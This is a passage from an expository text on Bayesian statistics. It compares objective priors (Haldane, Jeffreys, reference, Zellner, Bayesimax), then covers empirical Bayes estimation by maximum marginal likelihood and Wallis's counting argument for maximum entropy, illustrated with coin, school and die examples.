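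For a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing heads, Jaynes imagined a population of people who hold every sort of belief about the next toss. A new piece of evidence multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. If the population is in total confusion, individuals change their minds but the overall distribution of beliefs does not. The distribution must therefore be flat in the logarithm of the odds, which means that the prior for θ is proportional to

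1 / [θ(1 − θ)]

This improper prior is usually called Haldane's prior, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. After r heads in n tosses, it gives an estimate of r/n, as long as there has been at least one head and one tail. Until then, the posterior is also improper and puts overwhelming weight on a coin that always lands the same way.

Jaynes saw this as a merit. A chemist who finds that one sample of an unknown compound dissolves in water expects every sample to dissolve, whereas a flat prior gives the next one only a 2/3 probability of dissolving. He concluded that a flat prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible, and Haldane's prior suits someone who doesn't. "Complete ignorance" is therefore too vague to determine a prior until someone specifies which changes to the problem would leave that ignorance unaltered.

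### Jeffreys and reference priors

Jeffreys found a reference measure that does not require a search for symmetries. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an observation x distinguishes one value of the parameter from its close neighbours:

I(θ) = E[−d² log p(x|θ) / dθ²]

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ). Changing to another parameter φ multiplies √I by |dθ/dφ|, which is also how a density changes, so the rule gives the same prior whichever parameter is used. Flat priors lack this property. Nineteenth-century statisticians put flat priors on the standard deviation, its logarithm, the variance or the inverse of the variance, and each choice led to a different posterior for the mean (Berger, 2025, *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*).

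For one toss of a coin, the Fisher information is 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. This is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin with θ = 0.01. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the frequency of heads, whereas a change from 0.50 to 0.51 is hard to detect. The Jeffreys prior is

p(θ) = 1 / [π√(θ(1 − θ))]

and it puts more probability where the tosses distinguish more finely. It belongs to the Beta family, whose densities are proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). Here a and b are both 1/2. They are both 1 for the flat prior, and observing a head adds one to a, while observing a tail adds one to b.

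The statistician José Bernardo proposed in 1979 to choose the prior that leaves the most for the data to add. For data x, the expected addition is

∫∫ p(θ) p(x|θ) log [p(θ|x) / p(θ)] dx dθ

which is the average relative entropy of the posterior to the prior. Maximising it for a single toss has a strange result. The best prior gives probability 1/2 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 to one that always lands tails. One toss then reveals which coin it is and adds a full bit, compared with 0.28 bits under a flat prior. This is hardly a picture of ignorance.

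Bernardo avoided such results by imagining k repetitions of the whole experiment and letting k grow without limit, so that the data would eventually reveal everything missing from the prior. *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) makes this rigorous and shows that the resulting reference prior does not depend on how one describes the parameter. In well-behaved problems with one parameter, it is the Jeffreys prior, so both rules give the same prior for the probability of heads when a coin is tossed a fixed number of times.

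The Jeffreys and reference priors differ when there are several parameters. Berger describes a case with 1,000 categories and three observations, two of them in the same category. The Jeffreys prior counts as half an observation in each category, or 500 in all, so the category with two observations gets a posterior probability of only 0.005. The reference approach avoids this by taking one parameter at a time and letting the prior depend on the quantity of interest. The drawback is that one model can have many reference priors. Bernardo accepts this in *Non-informative priors do not exist*, his published dialogue with Irony and Singpurwalla (1997), and says that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge". A reference prior represents knowledge that the data would dominate.

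### Zellner's prior and Vangala's

The econometrician Arnold Zellner compared the information in an observation with the information in the prior. His maximal data information prior maximises

∫ p(θ) [∫ p(x|θ) log p(x|θ) dx] dθ − ∫ p(θ) log p(θ) dθ

The inner integral is minus the entropy of an observation, so the first term rewards parameter values that make observations predictable. The second subtracts the information in the prior, which stops the prior from concentrating on those values alone. *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution* (2025), which applies Zellner's rule to a model of lifetimes, gives the motive: an experiment is worth doing only if its data add something to the prior. The solution is

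p(θ) ∝ exp[∫ p(x|θ) log p(x|θ) dx]

For a coin, Zellner's (2009) *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* gives this prior as 1.6186 × θ^θ (1 − θ)^(1−θ). Its density is about 0.81 at θ = 1/2, where tosses are least predictable, and rises to 1.62 at 0 and 1. Zellner presented it as a compromise between the flat prior and the Jeffreys and Haldane priors, which become infinite at both ends.

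Zellner's rule is generally consistent only under linear changes of parameter, although he notes that one can adapt it to other changes. Converting a square's side length from feet to metres doesn't affect the result, but using the square's area instead of its side length can.

Vangala (2025), in *Bayesimax Theory*, extends the forecasting game to priors. A player sees the data and then names a prior. The player's score is the logarithm of the density that the resulting posterior gives to the true parameter. Someone who already has a prior does best by naming it. A player who instead wants the best guaranteed result should name the prior that maximises the entropy expected to remain after the data, which is

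H(Θ|X) = H(Θ) − I(Θ; X)

Here H(Θ) is the entropy of the prior, and I(Θ; X) is the information the data are expected to add, as in Bernardo's formula. Bernardo sought a prior under which the data would add a lot of information, whereas a "Bayesimax" prior limits both the information it contains and the information the data will add.

Vangala searched the Beta family numerically for the best prior for a coin. For one toss, the best prior is nearly flat. For 100 tosses, its parameters a and b are both 5.53, which is equivalent to having seen about 11 tosses, half of them heads.

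The table compares these priors with a flat one. The last column gives the posterior mean of θ after 10 heads in 100 tosses.

| Prior | Probability that θ is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 | Probability that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6 | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.108 |
| Jeffreys and reference | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.104 |
| Zellner | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.106 |
| Bayesimax for 100 tosses | 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.140 |

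The first three priors give almost the same estimate, although they assign quite different probabilities to extreme coins. The Bayesimax prior assigns such coins almost no probability, and 100 tosses are not enough to outweigh this.

### Opposite pulls in large samples

With many tosses, the posterior is approximately a normal distribution with a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). After 100 tosses this is about 0.05 for a fair coin but only 0.01 for a coin with θ = 0.01. Extreme biases are therefore the ones about which the data say most. The two quantities that Bernardo and Vangala maximise are approximately

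information added ≈ H(Θ) + ½ E[log I(θ)] + ½ log (n / 2πe)

entropy remaining ≈ −½ E[log I(θ)] − ½ log (n / 2πe)

where E is the average over the prior. The Fisher information appears with opposite signs. A high value counts in favour of a bias under the reference rule and against it under Bayesimax, so the first puts more probability near 0 and 1, and the second moves it towards 1/2. Vangala calls the two criteria "diametrically opposed" in the limit.

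The two priors also respond differently to sample size. The first formula includes the entropy of the prior, H(Θ), which keeps the reference prior spread out however large n becomes. Berger and colleagues prove that the reference prior is the same for any fixed number of independent observations. In the second formula, H(Θ) cancels out, and no term of comparable size remains to keep the prior spread out. The Bayesimax prior therefore concentrates around 1/2, with a width that shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/4), so multiplying the number of tosses by 16 roughly halves the width.

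With the Bayesimax prior, someone who plans to toss a coin more often starts out more confident that it is nearly fair, because a cautious player prepares for the coin that is hardest to estimate, which is a fair one. Vangala tested the resulting estimates in a simulation with 100 tosses. They were most accurate near θ = 1/2 and got slowly worse towards the ends, where the estimates from the flat and Jeffreys priors improved rapidly. For a fair coin, the root-mean-square error is about 0.045 with the Bayesimax prior and 0.050 with the Jeffreys prior. For a coin with θ = 0.1, the errors are 0.048 and 0.030 respectively. The Bayesimax prior is almost equally accurate for every coin, but considerably less accurate than the Jeffreys prior if the coin is heavily biased.

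The pull towards 1/2 also depends on measuring the bias by θ. If we describe the coin by the logarithm of its odds instead, the Fisher information becomes θ(1 − θ), which is smallest near 0 and 1, so the Bayesimax rule favours heavily biased coins. Vangala acknowledges that the solutions may vary with the choice of parameter, and in this case the choice reverses the conclusion. The cube raised the same problem, which is serious for a prior that is supposed to represent an absence of information. The reference prior does not have this problem.

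### Dependence on the planned experiment

None of these rules uses the results of the tosses, so in that sense their priors are free of evidence. But the Jeffreys, reference, Zellner and Bayesimax priors all depend on p(x|θ), the model of how the data will arise, so they can change with the experiment even when nobody has learned anything new about the coin.

Suppose two experimenters each record 10 heads in 100 tosses. One planned to stop after 100 tosses, and the other planned to stop at the tenth head. Their likelihood functions are both proportional to θ¹⁰(1 − θ)⁹⁰ and differ only by a constant factor of ten. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives the same example with two physicists measuring how often a detector selects an event.

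The Jeffreys priors are different, however. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, explain that the Fisher information in the whole experiment is the information in one observation multiplied by the expected number of observations. Waiting for r heads takes r/θ tosses on average, so the second experimenter's prior gains a factor of 1/√θ and becomes proportional to

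1 / [θ√(1 − θ)]

This prior is improper and gives more weight to coins that rarely land heads, because the experimenter would toss them for longer. The first experimenter's estimate is 0.1040 and the second's is 0.0995.

Zellner's rule also depends on the plan, but differently. If the observation is the number of tosses up to the first head, the rule gives a prior proportional to θ(1 − θ)^((1−θ)/θ). This prior falls to zero as θ approaches zero, while the Jeffreys prior for the same experiment becomes infinite, so the two rules disagree about coins that almost never land heads, even though both are meant to add minimal information.

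The main objection to such priors comes from the likelihood principle. As Berger states it, the likelihood function contains everything an experiment can tell us about θ, so two experiments with proportional likelihood functions provide the same information. In 1962, the statistician Allan Birnbaum proved that this follows from two principles that non-Bayesian statisticians already accepted. Bayesians who keep the same prior whatever the plan obey the likelihood principle, because the data enter Bayes' theorem only through the likelihood. The two experimenters violate it by using different priors. The textbook section *The likelihood principle and reference priors* objects that Jeffreys's rule makes an analysis depend on the experimenter's intentions. An experimenter who forgot whether she had meant to stop at 100 tosses or at ten heads could not use the rule to choose a prior, even though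 the coin and the record would be the same either way.

Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, replies that a prior can be objective only relative to some frame of reference, and that the statistical model is the natural one. On this view, objectivity requires violating the likelihood principle, but he thinks the violations are "extremely minor" in practice. The violation is that small for the 100 tosses, where the estimates differ by 0.0045 and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.03. With less data, it can be larger than Berger suggests. If the first head comes on the tenth toss, the estimate is 0.136 for someone who planned ten tosses and 0.095 for someone who planned to toss until a head came up.

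Another defence is that the prior should depend on the experimental plan. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) argues that a non-informative prior reflects how informative the data are likely to be about different values of θ, which depends on the experiment. It compares the two stopping rules and finds that posterior intervals contain the true value at closer to the stated rate when each experiment uses its own Jeffreys prior. The paper treats this as evidence against the likelihood principle. But the test averages over results that could have occurred but did not, and supporters of the principle deny that such results are relevant once the data are in.

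In Irony and Singpurwalla's dialogue, Bernardo gives a more fundamental answer. He treats a reference posterior as the answer to a "what if" question about what we could conclude if our prior knowledge were such that the data dominated it. That question changes with the experiment, so the prior may change too. He adds that he would not always be prepared to bet on the result, because his own beliefs might be quite different.

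This removes the inconsistency by giving up the claim that the prior describes what someone knows. It is a reasonable defence of reference priors as a standard for reporting results, where readers may want to see what the data imply without the author's opinions. It doesn't help a person who wants a prior to act on. The two experimenters should share a prior under Jaynes's basic demand, because an intention to stop at the tenth head is not information about the coin.

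## Choosing the prior under which the data are most probable

A person can choose a maximum-entropy or Jeffreys prior before seeing the data, but needs the data to choose a prior by maximum marginal likelihood. Maximum marginal likelihood rests on the view that a prior is a prediction about the world, and so can be right or wrong.

### Fitting a prior to several schools

If π is a candidate prior for an unknown quantity θ, its marginal likelihood for an observation x is

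m(x|π) = ∫ p(x|θ) π(θ) dθ

When there are several independent cases, each with its own θ, the marginal likelihoods multiply. The rule selects the π with the largest product.

Suppose five schools take a test. Each school has a true average θ, measured from the national average, and its result x follows a normal distribution around θ with a variance of 1. The candidate priors for θ are normal with mean 0 and variance A. The larger A is, the more the schools' true averages tend to differ, and if A = 0 they are all the same.

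A result is the sum of a true difference with variance A and an error with variance 1, so its marginal distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + A. For n schools the log marginal likelihood is

log L(A) = −(n/2) log [2π(1 + A)] − Σx² / [2(1 + A)]

where π is the number 3.14. The derivative is zero when 1 + A equals the average of x². The estimate of A is therefore the average of x² minus 1, or zero if that is negative.

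If the results are −2, 0, 1, 1 and 3, the average square is 3, so A is 2. The posterior mean for each school is A/(1 + A), or two thirds, times its result, so the estimates are −1.33, 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2. The school that scored 3 is probably good, but it probably also had some luck. If the true A is 2, these estimates have an expected squared error of 2/3, compared with 1 for the raw results.

When priors are judged by how probable they make the data, one that is too wide can be as bad as one that is too narrow. The five results are about 9.5 times as probable under A = 2 as under A = 0, because A = 0 makes the results −2 and 3 very improbable. They are about 4 times as probable under A = 2 as under A = 10, and about 580 times as probable as under A = 100, because a wide prior spreads its probability over results that did not occur.

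Datta and Polson (2026) relate this method to the James–Stein estimator, a result from the 1950s and 1960s, in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula*. If the marginal distribution has variance V, the posterior mean is (1 − 1/V)x. Replacing 1/V with its unbiased estimate, (n − 2)/Σx², gives the James–Stein estimator. For the five schools, the James–Stein estimator multiplies each result by 0.80 instead of 0.67. For 100 schools with the same average square, its factor is 0.673, so the two methods almost agree.

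With three or more cases, the James–Stein estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw results, whatever the true values are. So even someone who doubts that the θs came from any distribution has a reason to shrink the raw results. But Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, note that no estimator of several binomial probabilities is guaranteed to improve on the raw proportions in this way.

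### Priors as predictions

Under a prior with A = 0, the average square of the results from a thousand schools would almost certainly fall between 0.8 and 1.2. If it is 3 instead, the prior was wrong about how much schools differ.

Conditioning does not correct this mistake. When A is fixed in advance, each school's result affects beliefs about that school only, so results from a thousand schools could conflict with the prior without changing the estimate for the next one. The best reason for estimating A is that fixing it in advance means ignoring this evidence about what the prior describes.

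However, the test cannot distinguish priors that give the data the same marginal distribution. Suppose someone tosses each of a thousand different coins once. A prior that makes every coin fair and a flat prior both give heads a probability of 1/2, so the results cannot favor either prior, however many coins are tossed. Tossing each coin twice would help, because the two tosses match half the time if all the coins are fair and two thirds of the time under the flat prior. The argument is also weaker when there is only one θ, such as a physical constant, because there is no population for the prior to describe.

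Marginal likelihood can still measure predictive success in that case. By the definition of conditional probability,

log m(x₁, …, xₙ) = log m(x₁) + log m(x₂|x₁) + … + log m(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log score, as in the forecasting game, of a prediction that uses only the earlier observations. For example, suppose one coin lands heads three times, then tails, then heads twice. The table shows the probability of each result under four priors, given the earlier results, and each prior's total loss in bits.

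| Prior | H | H | H | T | H | H | Whole sequence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.024 | 5.39 |
| Jeffreys | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.021 | 5.61 |
| Certain that θ = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 6.00 |
| Certain that θ = 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.067 | 3.90 |

After the first few heads, the Jeffreys prior predicts another head more confidently than the flat prior does, so it loses more when the tail comes. A high total therefore means that the forecasts were good when they were made, not that a curve fitted afterwards matches the data. Priors can be compared in this way even by someone who thinks that no prior is "true".

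The last row shows the limit of the argument. The prior that is certain of 5/6 has by far the best score, but nobody would have proposed it before the tosses. Its score would be impressive if someone had, but when a person picks it because five of the six tosses were heads, the score no longer measures how well anyone predicted the tosses. Critics also object that conditioning on the same tosses would use the data twice. The identity is a good argument for comparing a few priors that people already had reasons to consider, but it does not justify searching every possible prior for the best score.

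### Learning from many similar cases

The danger of searching shrinks as the number of cases grows, because each case then has little influence on the prior. Robbins's accident formula was an early example of how much many cases can reveal. It follows from a property of the Poisson distribution:

θ p(x|θ) = (x + 1) p(x + 1|θ)

Averaging both sides over the prior and dividing by m(x) gives the posterior mean,

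E(θ|x) = (x + 1) m(x + 1) / m(x)

The prior enters the Bayes estimate only through the marginal probabilities, which one can estimate from the share of people with each count. Robbins showed that for any count the resulting estimate converges to the Bayes estimate, whatever the true prior is. For success rates estimated from r trials per case, his rule approaches only what someone who knew the prior could achieve with r − 1 trials.

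The accident formula is erratic where data are scarce. If the worst driver had five accidents, the formula predicts a rate of zero for that driver, because nobody had six. Maximum marginal likelihood avoids this by finding a prior and then calculating m(x) and m(x + 1) from it. Since the two probabilities come from the same prior, the estimate can't fall as the number of accidents rises.

Statisticians have since shown how close such estimates come to those of someone who knows the true prior. In *Poisson Empirical Bayes via Gamma-Smoothed Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, Kim (2026) studies Poisson counts when the true prior is a mixture of gamma distributions without very heavy tails. With n counts, having to estimate the prior adds expected squared error of at most the order of (log n)³/n, and no method has a better rate in the worst case. Going from a thousand counts to a million reduces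 this bound by a factor of 125. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, Kim and Sen (2026) prove that the extra error for normal observations also falls like 1/n, apart from a power of log n.

These results are the strongest support for the rule, because they concern actual errors and do not require anyone to guess the prior correctly. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (2012) gives conditions under which the posterior from the selected prior concentrates on the true distribution as observations accumulate. Priors chosen in advance usually have the same property, so this is not a reason to prefer the selected prior.

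The estimated prior can also be inaccurate even when the estimates of θ are good. Because of measurement error, quite different priors can imply almost the same distribution of results. Without further assumptions, the error in the estimated prior may shrink only logarithmically as the sample grows. The method can therefore give reliable estimates of each school's average with much less data than it needs to estimate the share of schools above a certain level.

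### The winning prior without restrictions

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function* (2026) distinguishes parametric empirical Bayes, which restricts the prior to a family such as the normal distributions with mean 0, from nonparametric empirical Bayes, which allows any distribution. Allowing any distribution has an odd result, although it sounds more open-minded.

With one observation, the marginal likelihood is an average of p(x|θ) over the prior, so it can't exceed the largest value of p(x|θ). The prior that maximizes it therefore puts all its probability on the θ that fits best. For 10 heads in 100 tosses, that θ is 0.1, and the count has probability 0.132 under this prior, compared with 0.0099 under the flat prior. Conditioning on the data doesn't change this prior, so the person ends up certain that θ = 0.1, even though the ordinary standard error of that estimate is 0.03.

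Restricting the candidates to the Beta family does not prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if there is at least one head and one tail, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as a + b grows without limit and a/(a + b) approaches the observed proportion. No finite a and b maximize it, and the estimate in the limit is the observed proportion. Symmetric Beta priors, with a equal to b, have the opposite problem when there is only one toss. They all give heads a probability of 1/2, so every member of the family makes the result equally probable.

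With many observations, each with its own θ, the winning prior is a set of point masses. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz introduced this nonparametric method in 1956, following Robbins's abstract, and Nan Laird and Bruce Lindsay later worked out the form of the solution. Polyanskiy and Wu (2020), in *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models*, explain it with a condition on the winning prior, π*. For any value θ, let

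D(θ) = (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ|θ) / m(xᵢ|π*)

D(θ) is the average, over the observations, of the ratio between each observation's probability under θ and its probability under π*, the prior that makes the data most probable. If D(θ) were above 1 at some θ, moving a little probability there would make the data more probable, which contradicts the choice of π*. Since the average of D(θ) over π* is exactly 1, π* can put probability only where D(θ) equals 1, which is at the highest peaks of the curve. For normal observations, there are finitely many such peaks.

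An example with two schools shows this. If their results are no more than 2 points apart, the prior that makes them most probable is a single point halfway between them, so both schools get the same estimate. If the results are further apart, the prior has two points. For results of −2 and 2, each point has probability 1/2 and lies within 0.002 of a result, so the estimates are almost the same as the raw results. Under the normal family, A would be 3 and the estimates would be −1.5 and 1.5.

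Lindsay proved that the number of point masses never exceeds the number of observations, n, which still leaves room for a lot of overfitting. But Polyanskiy and Wu show that when the true prior has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the number is usually only on the order of log n. They also show that a prior with that many point masses can produce a marginal distribution that is impossible to tell from the true one with n observations. So the point masses do little harm to predictions of new results, even though the problem sets no limit on their number.

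The solution may not be unique. In *Polylogarithmic Sparsity of Randomly Reweighted NPMLEs for Gaussian Mixtures*, Jiang (2026) deals with this by giving each observation a random weight close to one. With high probability, this yields a single solution with few support points, which also nearly maximises the ordinary likelihood.

A prior on a handful of points is hard to accept as a description of belief, though. It implies that a school's true average might be 1.31 or 2.04 but can't be anything in between, whatever later results show. The posterior for each school is also a set of points, so it doesn't give sensible intervals. The data are more probable under this prior than under any smooth one, so anyone who rejects it must be relying on something other than the data.

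### Limiting the candidates

The oldest remedy is to restrict the prior to a narrow family. In the school example, someone chose a normal prior centred on the national average before seeing the results. This helps even with one observation. A result of 3 gives a prior variance of A = 8 and an estimate of 2.67, instead of certainty that the true value is 3. *Restricted type II maximum likelihood priors on regression coefficients* (2017) recommends a similar compromise for choosing between statistical models, which is to keep the prior centred on the value the simpler model assumes and estimate only the variance. It describes centring the prior on the best-fitting coefficient as an extreme use of the method that favours the more complex model.

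However, the family may not include the true prior. Suppose half of all schools have a true average of −2 and half have a true average of 2. The average square will be close to 5, so A is about 4 and a result of 1 leads to an estimate of about 0.8. Someone who knew the true prior would estimate 1.93. More data will not correct this error.

A normal prior can also be unfair to exceptional cases. With A = 2, a school that scores 9 gets an estimate of 6, although an error of 3 points is very unlikely when the standard deviation is 1. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, allow for mistakes in the prior by considering distributions of the form

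π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Here π₀ is the prior someone has stated, ε is the amount of error they think possible, and q is a "contamination" chosen to maximize the marginal likelihood. Since ε is fixed, the data can change only a limited share of the prior.

The posterior is a weighted average of the posteriors from π₀ and q. *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) gives the weight on the posterior from π₀ as (1 − ε)m(x|π₀)/m(x|π). The table applies this to a single school, with a normal π₀ of variance 2 and ε = 0.1. If q can be any distribution, the one that makes the data most probable is a point mass at the observed result.

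| Result | Estimate from π₀ | Posterior weight on π₀ | Estimate with contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.54 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 0.07 | 4.88 |
| 9 | 6.00 | 0.00001 | 9.00 |

Ordinary results still shrink, while an extreme one barely changes. But the chosen contamination is again a point mass, so after a result of 3, the person gives a probability of 0.46 to a true value of exactly 3. Berger and Berliner therefore also consider narrower classes, such as symmetric contaminations with a single peak. If q must be symmetric around zero and peak there, the q that makes a result of 5 most probable is uniform from about −6.4 to 6.4, and the estimate is 4.38. The answer now depends on π₀, ε and the permitted shapes of q, which someone must choose beforehand.

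One can also choose the contamination without using likelihood. In *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, Koenker and Gu (2026) choose the q that makes the estimation problem hardest, which limits the expected error for every θ. Their first example is a prior that puts half its probability on −2 and half on 2. Estimates based on that prior alone can have an unlimited expected squared error if the true value is far from both points. With ε = 0.2, the worst-case expected squared error is about 1.67, compared with 1 for the raw observation. They apply the same correction to a prior found by nonparametric maximum likelihood. This applies the worst-case reasoning behind maximum entropy to a prior that came from data, and it protects unusual individuals from large errors that a good average result can hide.

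Other remedies keep the nonparametric approach but make the prior smooth. A standard algorithm starts with a smooth prior and repeatedly replaces it with the average of the posteriors for the individual cases. Each step makes the data more probable and brings the prior closer to a set of points. In *Fast nonparametric near-maximum likelihood estimation of a mixing density*, Chae, Martin and Walker (2017) prove that a sequence of smooth estimates converges in this way and propose a rule for stopping early.

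Kim and Sen make the prior smooth by assuming that each θ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation c around its own centre. They estimate the distribution of the centres by maximum marginal likelihood. This distribution puts all its probability on a set of points, but the resulting prior for θ is a smooth mixture of normal curves.

Likelihood can't be used to choose c, because every smoothed prior was already a candidate in the unrestricted problem, so c = 0 always does at least as well. Kim and Sen instead look for the largest c compatible with the observed distribution, and reduce it if the loss of fit is too great relative to a penalty. They also impose a minimum of √(log log n / log n) to keep the prior smooth. When the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, this minimum is 0.53 for a thousand observations and still 0.44 for a million.

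In return, the method gives usable intervals. In a simulation where half the true values came from a normal distribution with mean −2 and half from one with mean 2, both with variance 1, the 95% intervals had an average length of 3.31, compared with 3.92 for the standard ones. In data from a 2002 study of American education, the average lengths were 4.44 and 10.07, respectively. The 95% is an average over all cases, so coverage may be lower for an unusual school. If the true prior has a normal component, the estimated prior also approaches it much faster than before. If it does not, as with the sharply peaked Laplace distribution, the guaranteed rate is again logarithmic.

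Even knowing the prior exactly would not determine c. A normal prior with variance 4 could combine centres with variance 3 and smoothing with variance 1, or the reverse. Kim and Sen resolve this by defining c as the largest value possible. Kim encounters the same ambiguity when using gamma distributions to smooth priors for Poisson counts, and chooses the smallest shape parameter that can represent the prior.

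One can also subtract a penalty for roughness from the log marginal likelihood. *Objective Priors in the Empirical Bayes Framework* (Klebanov, Sikorski and colleagues, 2018) points out that this amounts to placing a further prior on the candidate priors and selecting the most probable one. The selected prior is then "most likely" given the evidence, but it may not be the one that makes the evidence most probable.

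In 1963 Good proposed using entropy for this purpose, which means choosing the prior that maximises

log L(π) + γH(π)

When γ is zero, this is maximum marginal likelihood. As γ grows, the result approaches the prior with the highest entropy. For a continuous parameter, however, the entropy depends on the scale, as it did for the cubes, and Good acknowledged the objection that this made it somewhat arbitrary. Klebanov and colleagues replace the entropy term with relative entropy to the Jeffreys prior J and maximise

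log L(π) − γD(π‖J)

This gives the same answer on every scale, and with no data it gives the Jeffreys prior, if that is proper. To choose γ, they leave out each observation in turn, estimate the prior from the rest, and add up the log scores for the observations left out. Each observation is then forecast from a prior estimated without it, unlike in a search through all priors. But this determines only how strongly the penalty pulls the estimate towards the Jeffreys prior, which comes from the model and not from the data.

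## Likelihood arguments for the maximum-entropy distribution

One way to defend the maximum-entropy rule is to argue that the distribution it selects is the most probable one. The best-known argument of this kind is that the maximum-entropy distribution can arise in more ways than any other set of frequencies. Another is based on the fact that the member of an exponential family that makes the data most probable is itself a maximum-entropy distribution.

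### Counting the ways

In 1962 Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes a derivation that does not start from a measure of information. In it, someone divides a probability of 1 among the six faces of a die. They cut it into N equal pieces, where N is large, and drop each piece at random into one of six equally likely boxes, one for each face. The share of pieces in a box becomes the probability of that face. If the result violates a constraint, such as an expected value of 4.5, they empty the boxes and start again. Wallis proposed adopting the distribution that this procedure is most likely to produce.

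The pieces can fall in 6^N equally probable ways. The number of ways that put n₁ pieces in the first box, n₂ in the second and so on is

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!)

so the most likely distribution is the permitted one with the largest W. Stirling's approximation states that ln n! is close to n ln n − n when n is large. Applying it to each factorial, and writing fₖ for the share nₖ/N, gives

ln W ≈ N ln N − Σ nₖ ln nₖ = −N Σ fₖ ln fₖ

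The right-hand side is N times Shannon's entropy, which nobody assumed at the start.

The same formula counts sequences of throws. Oikonomou and Grünwald (2015), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, give the example of five balls thrown into three bins, which has 243 possible arrangements. Ninety of them put two balls in each of two bins and one in the third, while only three put all the balls in one bin. There are 21 possible sets of counts, and the six most even account for 150 of the arrangements.

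In a thousand throws, counts of 54, 79, 114, 166, 240 and 347 for faces one to six give an average of exactly 4.5 and nearly match Jaynes's distribution. Counts of 500 sixes and 100 of each other face also give an average of 4.5, but about 10⁵⁰ times as many sequences produce the first set of counts.

*Combinatorial Information Theory* calls this basis for entropy more fundamental than axioms or information theory because it gives a reason to maximise entropy, which is to find the most probable result. The paper also derives different entropies for systems that the formula for W does not describe. That is useful in physics, but it means the answer depends on what one counts. If every set of counts, rather than every sequence, were equally probable, no set would be preferable to another.

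### How closely the sequences agree

Jaynes worked out how far the entropy H of the frequencies in a typical sequence falls below the maximum, H_max, that the constraints allow. Among sequences of length N that satisfy the constraints, 2N(H_max − H) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables. The number of these variables, called the degrees of freedom, is the number of outcomes minus the number of constraints minus one. For a die with a fixed average, it is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4.

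A chi-squared variable with 4 degrees of freedom has a 95% probability of being below 9.49. Dividing 9.49 by 2N gives 0.0047 for 1,000 throws. So about 95% of the sequences that average 4.5 have an entropy within 0.0047 of the maximum, or between 1.609 and 1.614 using natural logarithms. Changing the counts above to 91 twos, 90 threes and 178 fours lowers the entropy by 0.004, which keeps it inside this range. The range is ten times as wide with 100 throws and a twentieth as wide with 20,000.

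The chi-squared distribution appears because, for any frequencies f with the required average, H(P*) − H(f) equals the relative entropy D(f‖P*). When f is close to P*,

D(f‖P*) ≈ ½ Σ (fₖ − pₖ*)² / pₖ*

and N times the sum is the chi-squared statistic that statisticians use to test whether data fit a distribution. Jaynes (1989), in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, recalls noticing the connection "quite by accident". While checking an old computer program, he saw that N times the entropy difference was always half the chi-squared value he had calculated earlier.

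The most common set of counts for 1,000 throws accounts for only about one permitted sequence in 70,000, but nearly all the other permitted sequences have similar frequencies. The result is therefore about a region rather than a single answer. Oikonomou and Grünwald object that earlier theorems of this kind did not establish how many trials are enough and required the constraints to hold exactly. Two shares can't add up to exactly 1/137, for instance, unless the number of trials is a multiple of 137. Their own bounds allow some tolerance in the constraints and give an explicit number of trials beyond which nearly all permitted arrangements have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy ones.

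Jaynes was checking figures from a real die, which the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf had thrown 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. The throws averaged 3.5983.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's frequencies | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.145 | 0.142 | 0.182 | 0.197 |
| Maximum entropy, average only | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.169 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| Maximum entropy, average and share of threes and fours | 0.164 | 0.170 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.187 | 0.193 |

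If the average had been the only constraint, the entropy of Wolf's frequencies should have been within 0.00024 of the maximum at the 95% level. It was 0.0051 below, more than twenty times as far. Jaynes attributed this to the shape of the die. In his explanation, the hollows for the spots made the six side lighter, which raised the average, and the die was slightly too long between its three and four sides, so those faces showed less often. Adding a constraint for the second defect reduces the gap to 0.00023, still slightly above the new 95% limit of 0.00020.

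Jaynes's proviso that the calculation must include every constraint actually operating is therefore strong. Someone who knew only the average of Wolf's die would have mispredicted how often threes and fours came up, even though the overwhelming majority of sequences with that average have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy prediction.

### The conditional limit theorem

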